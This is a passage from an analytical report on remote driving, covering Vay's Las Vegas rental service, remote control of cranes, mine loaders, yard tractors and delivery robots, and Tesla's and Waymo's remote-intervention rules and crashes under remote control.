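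*Training for the backbone of our future mobility service*, by Hans, v. Zastrow and Zaage, divides the course into four modules. The first covers the system, the rules of the road and a theory test. In the second, trainees learn to be safety drivers, who sit in the car and take over when a remote driver makes a mistake. All trainees must qualify as safety drivers before they start remote driving. This order seems sensible, because someone who has corrected another person's remote driving from inside the car will have a good idea of what goes wrong.

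In the third module, trainees move to the driving station and practise braking, swerving, and using the emergency button and the automatic safe stop on private ground. In the fourth, they drive on public streets with a safety driver on board. At one time, this module began with laps of the Las Vegas Arts District, and the safety driver later moved to the passenger seat. Nobody was in the car for the last part of the training.

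Press reports say a driver needs 1,000 km of remote driving before certification. Vay's description of the modules requires "a predetermined amount of kilometers" at each practical stage but doesn't give the number.

Vay monitors its drivers, reviews their performance regularly and makes them recertify every year. It also analyses data from the cars to decide what the training should cover. An ordinary motorist takes one test, often as a teenager, and may never take another. Vay's comparison of its drivers with ordinary motorists is strong on selection and supervision.

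### Vay's safety claims

In X107.5's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas*, von der Ohe says, "Our remote drivers can't speed." He adds that drunk driving isn't a problem either, because Vay's qualified drivers all work in one place. Nexar (2026), which makes crash-prediction software, published a longer version of the argument when it announced a partnership with Vay. According to the announcement, the remote drivers work in a controlled room without distractions and take scheduled breaks, and Vay monitors their driving continuously. Nexar says these measures address the main causes of fatal road accidents: distraction, fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and excessive speed.

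Vay's claims about drunk and distracted driving are reasonable for a supervised office. A drunk remote driver would have to get past colleagues and a team lead, and one who looked at a phone would do so under monitoring. The claim about speeding is slightly overstated. A fixed 25 mph cap prevents speeding where the limit is 25 mph or higher, but in a 15 mph zone the driver would still have to slow down, unless Vay's system also follows the local limit.

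Vay compares its drivers with people who drive badly, but even a sober, rested remote driver has to cope with delayed video and can't feel the car move. Removing drunk driving doesn't show how much risk those difficulties add. Vay's wording in the Nexar announcement partly allows for this, since it describes making remote driving safer than conventional driving as an objective. *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* calls safe remote driving "a strong claim" that needs strong evidence.

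Vay also points to independent testing and endorsement by TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's programme. TÜV SÜD assessed cybersecurity and functional safety, which concerns what happens when electronics fail. Neither assessment measured how often remote drivers crash.

The claims about Vay's remote drivers, even if all true, cover only part of the driving that the service produces. In a typical rental, the remote driver handles the short empty legs and the customer drives the rest, with no speed cap, supervisor or schedule of breaks. Vay checks driving records and restricts drivers under 21, but a customer can speed or drive drunk in a Vay about as easily as in any other rental car.

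### Remote driving as a stage on the way to automation

On its technology page, Vay names full autonomy as the end goal but criticises trying to reach it in one jump. It says that much of automated driving is already achievable with cheap equipment and a manageable research budget, and that the remaining problems are far more complex and expensive. A company with remote drivers can automate the easy part, such as keeping in lane or crawling through a traffic jam. People handle the rest, which for Vay includes crowded junctions and unpredictable pedestrians.

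In Vay's plan, remote drivers do all the driving at first. Recordings of their driving, and of customers at the wheel, become training data for Vay's driving software. Later, the remote drivers supervise the software as safety drivers would, but from a distance. Vay would extend the automated functions gradually and decide at each stage whether the next stage is worth the money. It intends to keep cameras as the main sensors, with forward-facing lidar or radar as a backup.

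The plan is attractive because the service earns money while the software improves. But once the software drives the routine parts, someone or something has to decide when it needs help, a problem Vay's present service avoids because a person drives all the time. Either the software has to recognise a bad situation early enough to call a person, as Waymo requires of its ADS, or the person has to watch constantly. Constant watching saves little labour, and it is dull enough that a supervisor may be slow to react at a crowded junction. Network delay would slow the response further.

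Parts of the mixed arrangement already exist outside the rental business. Vay's remote drivers help Kodiak Robotics' driverless trucks through complex low-speed stretches in Texas. In Las Vegas, Vay's partnership with Nexar is meant to warn remote drivers before a dangerous situation develops, starting with Vay's engineering fleet.

### Growth and prices in Las Vegas

Vay removed the safety driver from its Las Vegas cars in November 2023. On 17 January 2024 it opened the service to customers around the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the city's arts district, as DW's *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas* (2024) reported. Von der Ohe said at the time that the technology had taken five years to develop, according to Telematics Wire's *Vay debuts remote-controlled driverless fleet in Las Vegas* (2024). Vay (2025) explains that it started in the United States because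 Germany then had no clear route to approval. Zoox, Waymo and Motional also test vehicles in Las Vegas, according to 96.3 KKLZ's *Las Vegas Rolls Out Remote-Controlled Electric Car Service as Travel Options Grow* (2025).

The fleet consists of electric Kia e-Niros. In January 2025, Vay announced a local plant that can fit up to 16 cars a week with the remote driving equipment. The latest totals are from an announcement at the end of April (Vay, 2026).

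| Date | Cars | Trips since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2 | Launch | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| January 2025 | Not given | Over 6,000 | Vay |
| March 2025 | 50 | Over 10,000 (counted as riders) | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| July 2025 | Not given | Over 17,000 | Vay |
| End of 2025 | 100 | Not given | Vay |
| April 2026 | 175 | Over 60,000 | Vay |

Most of the growth is recent. Vay's customers took roughly 43,000 trips in the nine months to April 2026. That is about 156 a day, or between one and three per car, depending on the size of the fleet at the time. Waymo's figures for February 2026 work out at about 19 rides per vehicle per day, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because a Vay rental can last for hours. In total, Waymo was then providing about 57,000 rides a day, nearly as many as Vay had provided in over two years.

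Remote driving was quicker for Vay, a start-up that got empty cars onto public streets in about five years with cheap sensors, but it has not been quicker to reach a large number of people. Waymo has had far longer and has Alphabet's money, so the comparison isn't fair. Even so, the idea that full automation would have to wait for years now looks mistaken.

X107.5 reports that waits for a delivery have fallen from as much as 30 minutes to around 10, and Vay says the average is under 10 minutes. Some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing an old maximum with a new average. Vay still warns customers that waits at peak times can exceed the app's estimate. Since April, it has extended its delivery hours, which used to run from 6:30 a.m. to 10:00 p.m.

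Vay's prices have gone up. In March 2025 a customer paid 35 cents a minute to drive and 5 cents a minute while parked. Vay now charges a base fare of 99 cents plus 25 cents a minute and 60 cents a mile, with 10 cents a minute while parked and $2.99 for remote delivery. The Review-Journal's example, a 15-minute trip of just over 5 miles from the university to Chinatown, cost $5.25 at the old rates and now costs about $7.75, or nearly $11 with delivery.

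Vay still advertises its service at about half the price of ride-hailing and offers a refund to customers who don't save that much. In 2025, the Review-Journal described this offer without mentioning an exception for deliveries. The offer now covers only rentals in which the customer both collects the car and parks it, so that no remote driver is used.

### Vay's record in Europe

In September 2021 Vay planned to start its first commercial service in Europe as early as 2022, but that service did not open. Vay was testing in Berlin and Hamburg with safety drivers on board, and in December 2022 Hamburg's transport authority gave it an exemption to drive without them. polisMOBILITY's *Vay embarks on maiden voyage in Hamburg* describes a permit for a test area in the district of Bergedorf.

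In February 2023 Vay announced that one of its cars had driven through Hamburg with nobody inside, which it called a first for a European public road. The cars made only test drives on a fixed route and carried no customers. In Berlin, according to Hans and colleagues, Vay kept safety drivers in the cars. *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, from heise online, reports tests without safety staff in both cities, so either Vay later removed the safety drivers in Berlin or the article conflates the two cities. It also reports that Vay has driven cars in Berlin from Barcelona.

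Germany has allowed remote driving from control centres under a national regulation since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period. Vay welcomed the regulation and said it would enable the company to launch and scale commercially. The regulation provides a route to approval, but heise online still described the German car-sharing business that month as something Vay wished to build.

Plans got further in Belgium, where TNW (2024) reported that a launch with Poppy, a car-sharing company, would go ahead if regulators agreed. In February 2025, Poppy and its sister company Ush began using Vay's technology to deliver rental cars in the Port of Antwerp-Bruges. Tech.eu's *Belgium’s 1st remote-driven car service debuts, pioneering Europe’s first revenue-generating driverless operations* (2025) presented this as Europe's first driverless operations to earn revenue, and Vay's newsletter, *Industry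 latest*, called it Europe's first commercial remote-driving service.

The details in Vay's *Ush and Poppy launch Belgium's first remote-driven car service* (2025) are more modest. The operation began as a "test phase" with two cars on a defined route, for employees of one maritime company, Boluda. It may well have earned revenue, but it was not yet open to the public, and the first rides were not driverless because a safety driver sat in the car to monitor them.

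Ush planned to add a second route within months, cover the whole port without safety drivers by the end of 2025, and then move into the city of Antwerp, where Poppy hoped for a full commercial launch from 2026. Vay mentions none of these plans in its April 2026 announcement. There it anticipates expanding to more American cities, while its help page describes a company focused on the Las Vegas Valley with "no immediate expansion plans". Of the services Vay has announced since 2021, it describes only the one in Las Vegas as open to the general public.

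## Remote driving in ports, mines, yards and on sidewalks

Some industrial sites ran heavy machines by remote control before Vay existed. Two cranes at a rail freight terminal in Bettembourg, Luxembourg, have worked with remote operating stations since 2015, according to Hoist Magazine. Mines also run underground loaders remotely, and delivery robots have since brought remote driving to public sidewalks. These uses are evidence that remote driving works, but how much they support remotely driven cars depends on what the operators control and what surrounds their machines.

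### Quay cranes

A quay crane moves containers between a ship and the wharf. The driver usually sits in a glass-floored cabin under the boom, which at DP World's terminal in Fremantle, Western Australia, is 38 metres up. DP World plans to move the drivers of the terminal's four cranes to desks in a nearby building. The dockworkers' union called this automation, which would have required months of negotiation under their employment agreement, and the dispute went to the Federal Court of Australia. The judgment, *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (Banks-Smith, 2026), describes the planned operation in unusual detail.

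At the desk, the driver will watch the load on camera screens and work two joysticks that copy the ones in the cabin. The crane moves only while the driver holds the joysticks, as it does today. Laser sensors warn of obstacles and slow the crane. They also measure the gap between two containers that the crane is about to lift together, though the driver can override the measurement.

A second driver stays on the ship and gives directions by radio when the first can't see. A foreman on the wharf makes sure the crew stand in the right places and no pedestrians or vehicles are in the way. DP World plans to take one person off the crane but keep a trained crew around it.

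Two Fremantle drivers had tried the equipment at DP World's terminal in Busan, South Korea. One of them told a safety meeting that he had not always been in full control, because the system assisted with the final line-up. The company's crane trainer, who had used the technology himself, testified that the system assists only while the driver is giving an input. The judge, Banks-Smith, accepted the trainer's account and ruled in July 2026 that the plan was not automation under the agreement. The ruling took remote control to mean continuous human operation from a distance, and automation to mean a process that runs without human intervention.

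In Busan, after no more than two hours on a simulator, the two drivers worked a real crane at 40 and 30 container moves an hour, both above the usual rate at Fremantle. Crane drivers can evidently learn to use the new desk quickly. But these results can't show that remote control is faster, because they come from only two drivers in a different port, with nobody working from a cabin for comparison. DP World hopes for only 1.6 more moves an hour, about 5% of the agreement's target of 30. Some of that gain might come from quicker changeovers, since drivers swap every two hours and a swap can take up to 20 minutes.

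Larger operations already exist. Busan has 22 remotely operated cranes, according to *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). In Hamburg, the port company HHLA planned to bring its first three into full operation at the Altenwerder terminal in February 2026 and to replace all 14 cranes there by 2030. About 70 crane operators had completed simulator training by January, according to HHLA's *Innovative leap in the Port of Hamburg* (2026).

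Even with remote control, each quay crane usually has its own operator because so much of the work still needs a person, according to ABB, which supplies the equipment. In the yard, one operator can supervise about 25 of the automated cranes that stack containers. The way these cranes get help at one Hamburg terminal is much closer to Waymo's pool of agents than to a driver at a wheel. ABB says that when a stacking crane will need help, for example to serve a visiting truck, its job goes to a remote operator before the crane reaches the holding position, so the operator can be ready when it arrives.

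The network is also easier to provide than on a road, because a crane that runs on rails can trail a cable behind it and a car can't. Point-to-point fibre is the most reliable connection for a remote crane, according to Port Strategy's *Off the dock*, and video uses more of the capacity than anything else.

Suppliers' claims about productivity vary. Siemens promises output "comparable" to that of a crane with a cabin, provided the network has little delay. Konecranes claims in a promotional video about yard cranes, reported in Port Technology's *De-Coupling the Crane and Operator*, that remote operation can turn the 20% of time that cranes now spend idle into working time. That assumes operators can always switch to a crane with work to do, and that the idle cranes weren't waiting for trucks.

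DP World's terminal at Yarimca in Turkey has eight remote quay cranes and eight remote gantry cranes. Hoist Magazine reported that incidents causing lost working time there fell by 50% from 2018. DP World says the cranes reduced the number of people on foot in the terminal, which could plausibly prevent injuries. But the same safety programme also introduced compulsory training and penalties for drivers who broke the rules, so the fall can't be attributed to the cranes alone.

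### Yard tractors and forklifts

Terminal tractors pull containers around a port and share the ground with other vehicles. Fernride, a German company, runs three of them without anyone on board at HHLA's terminal in Muuga, Estonia. Before it could remove the safety drivers in 2025, it needed certification from TÜV SÜD under European machinery rules and approval from the Estonian Transport Administration.

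The tractors normally drive themselves. One remote operator watches all three and can send a simple command or take full control in an unusual situation. FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe* gives the example of a bird blocking a tractor's path. The operators are the terminal's own truck drivers, retrained for the job, and their knowledge of the yard presumably helps.

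Fernride started with constant remote driving. *Fernride*, an unofficial company profile by kvynlim, describes a plan whose first stage gave each vehicle its own operator, with a steering wheel, pedals and screens. In the second stage, the operator stepped in only when the vehicle could not resolve a situation itself. Much like Vay, Fernride reasoned that full autonomy was years away and that remote driving could fill the gap.

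Fernride describes its model as one operator to four tractors, and aimed for one to six in 2026 and one to eight by 2027. But at launch there were only three tractors, and the expansion its chief executive described, two operators for six tractors, would have kept the ratio at one to three. According to the profile, the drone maker Quantum Systems bought Fernride in December 2025, so the targets may no longer reflect the new owner's plans.

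The case for remote driving is weaker for forklifts. Phantom Auto, which offered remote driving for forklifts and other vehicles, has closed. At Fremantle, forklift and yard truck drivers will stay on board their vehicles even after the crane drivers move to an office.

### Loaders and dozers in mines

Mines have a stronger reason than ports to get the operator out of the machine. An underground loader scoops up broken rock, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out, often in heat and dust and with some risk of a rockfall. *Emerging Ergonomics Issues and Opportunities in Mining* describes distance from such hazards as a significant health benefit of remote operation, but adds that mines must then design a good workplace for operators who sit at screens.

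At Northparkes, an Australian mine, the loader drives itself from the rock pile to the dump point, tips its bucket and drives back. An operator on the surface then takes control, fills the bucket and hands the loader back. Mining Monthly gives the split as 80% autonomous and 20% remote.

This division makes sense because, as Mining Technology explains, remote drivers underground can't go as fast as a driver on board and lose the sound and feel that would warn them of changing conditions. Hauling takes up most of the loader's cycle, so a slow remote driver would waste a lot of time there. Filling a bucket happens in one place and needs judgement about an irregular heap of rock.

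Some systems fall between remote assistance and remote driving. In Sandvik's *AutoMine® Tele-Remote*, the operator gives the loader a direction and a maximum speed, and the machine scans the tunnel and steers itself. Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Underground* offers three levels of control, including a semi-autonomous "copilot" mode and full remote control for loading and unloading. Operators can also work near the machines. At a mine in New South Wales, they control loaders from cabins mounted on Toyota Land Cruisers, according to Trade Earthmovers. *Aramine AutoNav makes mining safer at Reward Gold Mine* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) describes a recent installation on a small loader, which its operator runs from a compact hut.

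Remote operation can also reduce the number of dozer operators a surface mine needs. In an example from Equipment Journal's *Mining operations worldwide are improving efficiency with the use of teleremote equipment*, one dozer cleans up around a shovel and another works at a dump. Each is on standby for part of a 12-hour shift, but with drivers on board, the mine has to staff both. One remote operator can switch between them, much as Vay's remote drivers switch between cars.

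#### How much the mines gain

The better evidence suggests that remote driving raises a mine's output mainly by letting machines work more hours. At Northparkes, the loaders moved only slightly more rock per hour than human drivers did, and the main improvement came from using the machines for more of the day. According to Mining Magazine, a remote loader can keep working while people are out of the tunnels for blasting, and a new shift can take over without travelling to the machine.

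Caterpillar claims much larger gains, with 40% higher utilisation and 34% more operating time. It attributes them partly to quicker shift changes and fewer collisions with tunnel walls, but does not say which mines it measured or what it compared them with. A mine with long walks between shifts might see gains that large, but the figures are a poor guide for a typical mine.

Tariq's thesis on LKAB's Swedish mines, *LHD operations in sublevel caving mines*, made a fairer comparison by using only data from times when manual and semi-autonomous loaders were working in the same area, down to the same tunnel and dumping point. The manual loaders carried 0.34 tonnes more per load on average, though the difference wasn't consistent across the mine. If a loader carries about 15 tonnes, that is a loss of roughly 2%, which half an hour of extra work a day would recover. So remote and automated loaders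 can be slightly worse at the task and still pay for themselves.

#### Keeping people clear

An underground mine can close a tunnel to people while a loader works in it, but more safeguards are needed when an operator stands near the machine with a portable transmitter. The Government of British Columbia requires mines to provide a safe place for the operator with a clear view of the work, have a plan for recovering a machine that breaks down, and prevent nearby operations from interfering with the signal. The transmitter must trigger an emergency stop if it tilts more than 8.5 degrees from level, presumably because the operator may have fallen.

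A machine may have to do a lot for its remote operator. *HEAP* (2021) describes a walking excavator, built for even more dangerous ground, with four legs that adjust to the terrain. It dug a 200-metre cable trench through soil full of live Second World War ammunition and brought up a large amount of the ammunition without endangering any workers. Five cameras sent video with a delay of only 100 milliseconds.

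Even with a good video link, the operator could not feel whether all four legs were on the ground, and the machine might have fallen over. An automatic system balanced the machine so that the operator could concentrate on the digging arm, and experienced operators considered the system irreplaceable.

### Coco's move away from constant remote driving

Of these vehicles, sidewalk delivery robots are the most like cars because they travel among people who have no training and never agreed to be near them. Starship, the largest sidewalk delivery operator, has more than 2,000 robots and has made 8 million deliveries, according to Sacra's *Ground Delivery Precedes Dedicated Infrastructure*. Coco, which launched in Los Angeles in 2020, is a more useful example because people drove its robots remotely at first.

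Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy without any major deployment. Coco chose to deploy remotely piloted robots immediately and use the growing fleet to train an autopilot. Vay's plan for cars follows the same reasoning.

In April 2025, people were still essential to Coco's delivery service. DoorDash had begun using Coco's remotely piloted robots in Los Angeles and Chicago, and *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described pilots who watched the camera feeds and took control at places such as busy intersections and construction zones. By October, Coco's chief AI scientist was describing a broad research programme on self-driving sidewalk robots in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025).

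Coco Robotics (2026) officially announced a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" with its Coco 2 robot in February 2026. By April, its fleet had reached roughly 1,000 robots across the United States and Europe, according to Fortune (2026). New areas still need preparation. When Coco brought 20 robots to a district of Jersey City, it had to finish mapping the sidewalks before autonomous deliveries could begin (Redmond, 2026, *More self-driving food delivery robots roll into Jersey City*).

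Labour is the obvious reason for the change. A pilot who drives one robot to a customer's door spends about as much time as a courier would, for an order that may bring in only a few dollars in delivery fees. Coco's management wants one operator to handle several robots and step in only for unusual cases, according to an interview summarised in Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*. Coco built its system to hand over control in under 300 milliseconds, and can reassign idle operators to robots in other countries.

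So far, "full autonomy" is Coco's own description, and the record of other robots gives some reason for caution. Serve, a competitor, estimated that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. *CostNav* (2025) uses that figure to model the cost of remote help. If the rest took up 20% of a robot's time, one person could cover at most five robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time.

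Research systems can need people far more often. In a test reported in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), a human operator had to take control of a new sidewalk autopilot four times over a 400-metre route. Two versions of an earlier system needed 11 and 19 interventions, but even the new system's rate would mean about ten on a one-kilometre delivery. The new system also avoided pedestrians in only 76% of the staged encounters. A commercial robot should do much better than a laboratory prototype, but outsiders cannot tell how much better unless the company publishes its intervention rate.

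Staff may also work outside a control room. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found human operators discreetly walking behind robots that appeared to be on their own, a practice it called "staged autonomy". Shop staff also had the extra work of loading the robots and answering alerts from a separate app. The study doesn't show that Coco does the same, but it does show that observers can learn little about the staff a vehicle or robot needs from seeing no driver on board.

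Occasional help is also a different job from driving. The operator has to notice which of several robots is in trouble and quickly understand its situation, while a remote pilot with a single robot already knows which one to watch. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of people who monitor robots, reviews earlier findings that badly designed screens raise an operator's workload and draw attention to the wrong things.

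Coco is making the change while moving into harder conditions. Its new robot can leave the sidewalk and travel at up to 13 mph in streets and bike lanes where the law allows. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, expects that attentive drivers will be able to avoid the brightly coloured robots but that distracted ones may cause a series of minor accidents. A robot has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 13 mph as at 5 mph. If it stops suddenly in a bike lane, a cyclist behind it will have more trouble avoiding it than a pedestrian would on a wide sidewalk.

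### How far this supports remote driving in traffic

The conditions around these machines differ from those around a car in several ways at once.

| Machine | Where it works | Usual connection | If it stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay crane | On rails, with a trained crew around it | Fibre-optic cable | The load hangs until the driver resumes |
| Underground loader | In tunnels that the mine can close to people | The mine's own network | It blocks the tunnel and work waits |
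| Yard tractor | In a private terminal | The terminal's wireless network | Yard traffic waits or goes round |
| Sidewalk robot | On public sidewalks and crossings, now sometimes in bike lanes | Public mobile networks | It may obstruct a pedestrian, or a vehicle may hit it |
| Vay car | On public streets, without highways | Several public mobile networks | It may stand in a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit it |

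The last column matters most. Every one of these machines needs a safe response to a lost connection. A crane or a loader can simply stop, and the delay costs money but seldom puts anyone in danger. A car that stops abruptly on a road can cause a crash. To avoid that, it has to drive itself to the kerb, which takes some of the self-driving ability that remote driving was supposed to make unnecessary.

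Supporters of remote driving rightly reply that a company can recreate some of these conditions on a public street, as Vay does with its speed cap, network checks and empty cars. The industrial sites also show that a skilled person can control a large machine accurately through a screen, which was long in doubt. The crane drivers at Busan could do this almost at once, and the excavator operator managed it while working among live shells.

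But those operators were mostly lifting and digging in a place they knew, where nobody would step out from behind a parked van. Vay can choose quiet streets, but it can't close them to pedestrians or brief every motorist on safety. A slow, light robot is less dangerous than a car if its operator fails to see someone, so even Coco's years of piloted deliveries provide fairly little evidence about the risk from a vehicle that weighs well over a tonne.

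The trend away from constant remote control in these industries is also evidence against remote driving as a permanent way to move cars. Northparkes leaves the hauling to software and uses a person only to operate the bucket. Fernride and Coco both started with a person in constant control, then moved towards help on demand. Quay cranes are the main exception. They are expensive and each keeps a large crew busy, so one more wage makes little difference, but it would matter much more for a car giving cheap rides across town.

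The industrial record therefore best supports short, slow movements under a trained person's control, in places where the vehicle can stop safely. Vay's deliveries fit that description fairly well on a quiet street, but less well at a busy junction. Remote driving with passengers in fast traffic has not been tested on any of these machines.

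## The case for combining the two, with remote driving as a last resort

Tesla allows its remote staff this kind of short, slow control. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 and in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. The staff can advise a car, much as Waymo's agents do, but they may also drive it when everything else has failed.

The argument for this model is that advice only works if the ADS is working well enough to use it. A car that has lost track of its surroundings, or that rejects every path an assistant suggests, stays where it is until somebody reaches it. Suppose a fleet's cars get stuck 1,000 times a day and advice frees 990 of them. If a field crew takes 30 minutes to reach each of the other ten, they stand still for a total of five hours. A remote operator who needs three minutes per car would cut that to half an hour, which would mostly benefit passengers and the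 traffic behind.

The experts consulted by Brecht and colleagues preferred remote driving for a left turn across heavy traffic. This gives little support to Tesla's version of the argument, because a car limited to 10 mph shouldn't be making that turn.

### Tesla's rules for taking control

Tesla explained its rules to Senator Markey in a letter of 26 March 2026. A session starts when the ADS or a rider requests help. The request joins a queue, and software assigns it to an operator, who can't connect to a car at will. The operator can talk to the rider, give the ADS advice, or change the car's path. They can also send single commands, such as moving the car a short distance forwards or backwards, locking or unlocking the doors, changing the destination, and rebooting a system.

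An operator may take direct control only "after all other available intervention actions have been exhausted". The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and the ADS must grant access. The car can then go no faster than 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or one of its own field representatives.

Before driving remotely, the operator must sign in with hardware-based multi-factor authentication. Tesla's system also verifies the connection quality and confirms that the car's own systems are healthy before the car accepts any command. Tesla also says in this part of the letter that direct input must start from a standstill, which is stricter than the 2 mph it gives earlier. Tesla limits both speed and acceleration, and may withhold some functions depending on the car's situation.

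Much of the reduction in risk comes from the speed cap. With a 0.3-second delay, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres before it responds, and it has 16% of the kinetic energy it would have at Vay's 25 mph.

But none of the listed checks establishes that the way ahead is clear, and Tesla doesn't say whether the ADS still brakes for obstacles while an operator is driving. Whether it should is a hard design choice. A car may be stuck because its software detects an obstacle that isn't there, and it will stay stuck if that software can override the operator. If the software can't, the operator has to spot every hazard through the cameras.

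### Five crashes under remote control

Companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that Tesla withheld its crash descriptions as confidential until May 2026, when it released all 17. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, but in two of them a remote operator had taken control.

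Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) added a third case in July. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises later Electrek reporting, added two more from NHTSA's September release. The injury and scrapes listed in the table's first two rows come from Celebs Over 50's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

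| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward; the operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | Minor injuries to the safety monitor on board, who did not stay in hospital |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation; the operator took over and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped fender and tyre; Tesla reported no injuries |
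| May 2026, Houston | The operator was getting the car out of a dead-end street and hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Property damage only |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV; the operator moved it forward into the SUV | 0.4 mph | Property damage only |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was taking the car through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph | Property damage only |

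The count was still five in November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla that covers crashes up to September. In four of the five cases, Tesla had told NHTSA that the car had stopped or could not proceed, which is consistent with using remote driving as a last resort. The published accounts don't show whether the operators tried advice or a nudge first.

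The first two crashes fit Tesla's stated purpose less well. Remote control is meant to avoid waiting for someone to reach the car, but a safety monitor, an employee who supervises the ride, was already in it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitor was behind the wheel both times. If so, the monitor could presumably have driven the car out.

Both crashes had also happened before Tesla wrote to Markey. He had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part, and Tesla did not answer. It said that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets.

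Delay probably didn't cause the August crashes, because a car at 0.4 mph moves only about 5 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. The operators more likely misjudged the gap, which is easy to do on a screen. A lower speed limit wouldn't prevent that mistake. The low speed did keep the damage small, but if the car had hit a child sitting behind the dumpster, even 1 mph might not have been slow enough to prevent injury.

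Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because crash reports contain only crashes. Tesla doesn't publish how often operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a takeover ends in a crash. The three crashes since Tesla began removing the safety monitors in January 2026 would be 0.3% of takeovers if operators had taken control 1,000 times in that period, and 10% if they had done so 30 times.

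Per mile, remote driving's crash record almost certainly looks much worse than the ADS's. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, three of them under remote control. Even 1,000 takeovers of 50 metres each would total only about 31 miles. The comparison is harsh on remote driving, because operators take over only where the software could not continue, and because a 0.4 mph bump counts as a crash. Still, Tesla can't treat the risk of these movements as negligible just because they are short.

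### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road is much narrower. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt a car in the lane next to the shoulder to creep forward a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. It's debatable whether this counts as driving, but the agent can't steer freely or choose a higher speed.

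The case for having such a tool is strong. At 2 mph a car needs about five seconds to cover its own length, so it could leave the lane in well under a minute. A car that waits for a crew stays in front of fast traffic for far longer, and the crew then has to work there too.

Waymo said in a letter dated 17 February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. UA.News repeated this after the September data release, relying on the same letter. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. But a crash report wouldn't reveal a use that went smoothly, so Waymo's statement has no newer confirmation and no evidence against it.

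The Houston crash doesn't really fit the situation Waymo's tool is for, though Electrek describes it as almost exactly that. The Tesla was at the end of a residential street and had to get back out, which the tool probably couldn't have done by creeping forward at fixed angles. A tool this limited is safer partly because it solves fewer problems. If advice had failed, a Waymo stuck in that street would have had to wait for a field crew.

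### Kodiak's trucks and Bliq's cars

Remote driving can also be used outside emergencies. According to X107.5, Vay's remote drivers help Kodiak's trucks navigate customers' sites and interpret police signals, and the trucks then return to full autonomy.

Handovers to a remote driver are predictable at a customer's yard because Kodiak knows when a truck will arrive. A driver could be ready in advance, as ABB's crane operators are, and the truck can wait at the gate if nobody is free. Kodiak doesn't know in advance when a truck will meet a police officer directing traffic through a crash scene. However, Aurora handles traffic guards with remote advice alone, so police signals are weaker evidence that a truck needs a remote driver.

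Low speed also offers less protection when the vehicle is a truck. A fully loaded American truck can weigh about 36 tonnes, about twenty times as much as one of Vay's Kias. At 5 mph it has as much kinetic energy as the Kia at about 22 mph.

Bliq, a company in Berlin, starts with remote driving rather than keeping it as a last resort. According to its *Driverless Cars on Subscription*, the company converts existing vehicles and rents them out for long periods. Licensed remote operators bring the cars onto public roads today, with an "autonomy layer" that grows over time. The plan resembles Vay's, except that Bliq's customers sit in the passenger seat and need no driving licence. A remote operator's mistake could therefore injure the customer, who may be unable to take the wheel.

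### Who has control at each handover

A combined system is safe only if exactly one party, the operator or the ADS, is driving at any moment and both have correct information about which one it is. If each relies on the other to watch for pedestrians, neither will watch for them. The companies describe the start of a handover better than the end.

| Arrangement | Before | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
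| Tesla | The ADS, which stops or slows to 2 mph and has to grant access | The remote operator, up to 10 mph | Tesla doesn't describe how the ADS takes the car back |
| Waymo's 2 mph tool | The ADS, which has stopped the car | The agent prompts the movement; Waymo says its staff never perform the driving task | The car stands on the shoulder; Waymo doesn't describe the next step |
| Kodiak and Vay | The truck's ADS | Apparently a Vay driver, though X107.5 says only that the driver "assists" | The ADS resumes |
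| Bliq | A remote operator, with some automation | Bliq's account doesn't divide the tasks between them | Not described |

Tesla's handover is the clearest of the four because the car is stopped or nearly stopped. The operator has time to look around before touching the controls and doesn't have to take over mid-manoeuvre. Handing the car back could be just as simple if the operator stops first and the ADS then checks its position and surroundings from scratch. Without that check, the ADS might set off with the same errors about its surroundings that got it stuck.

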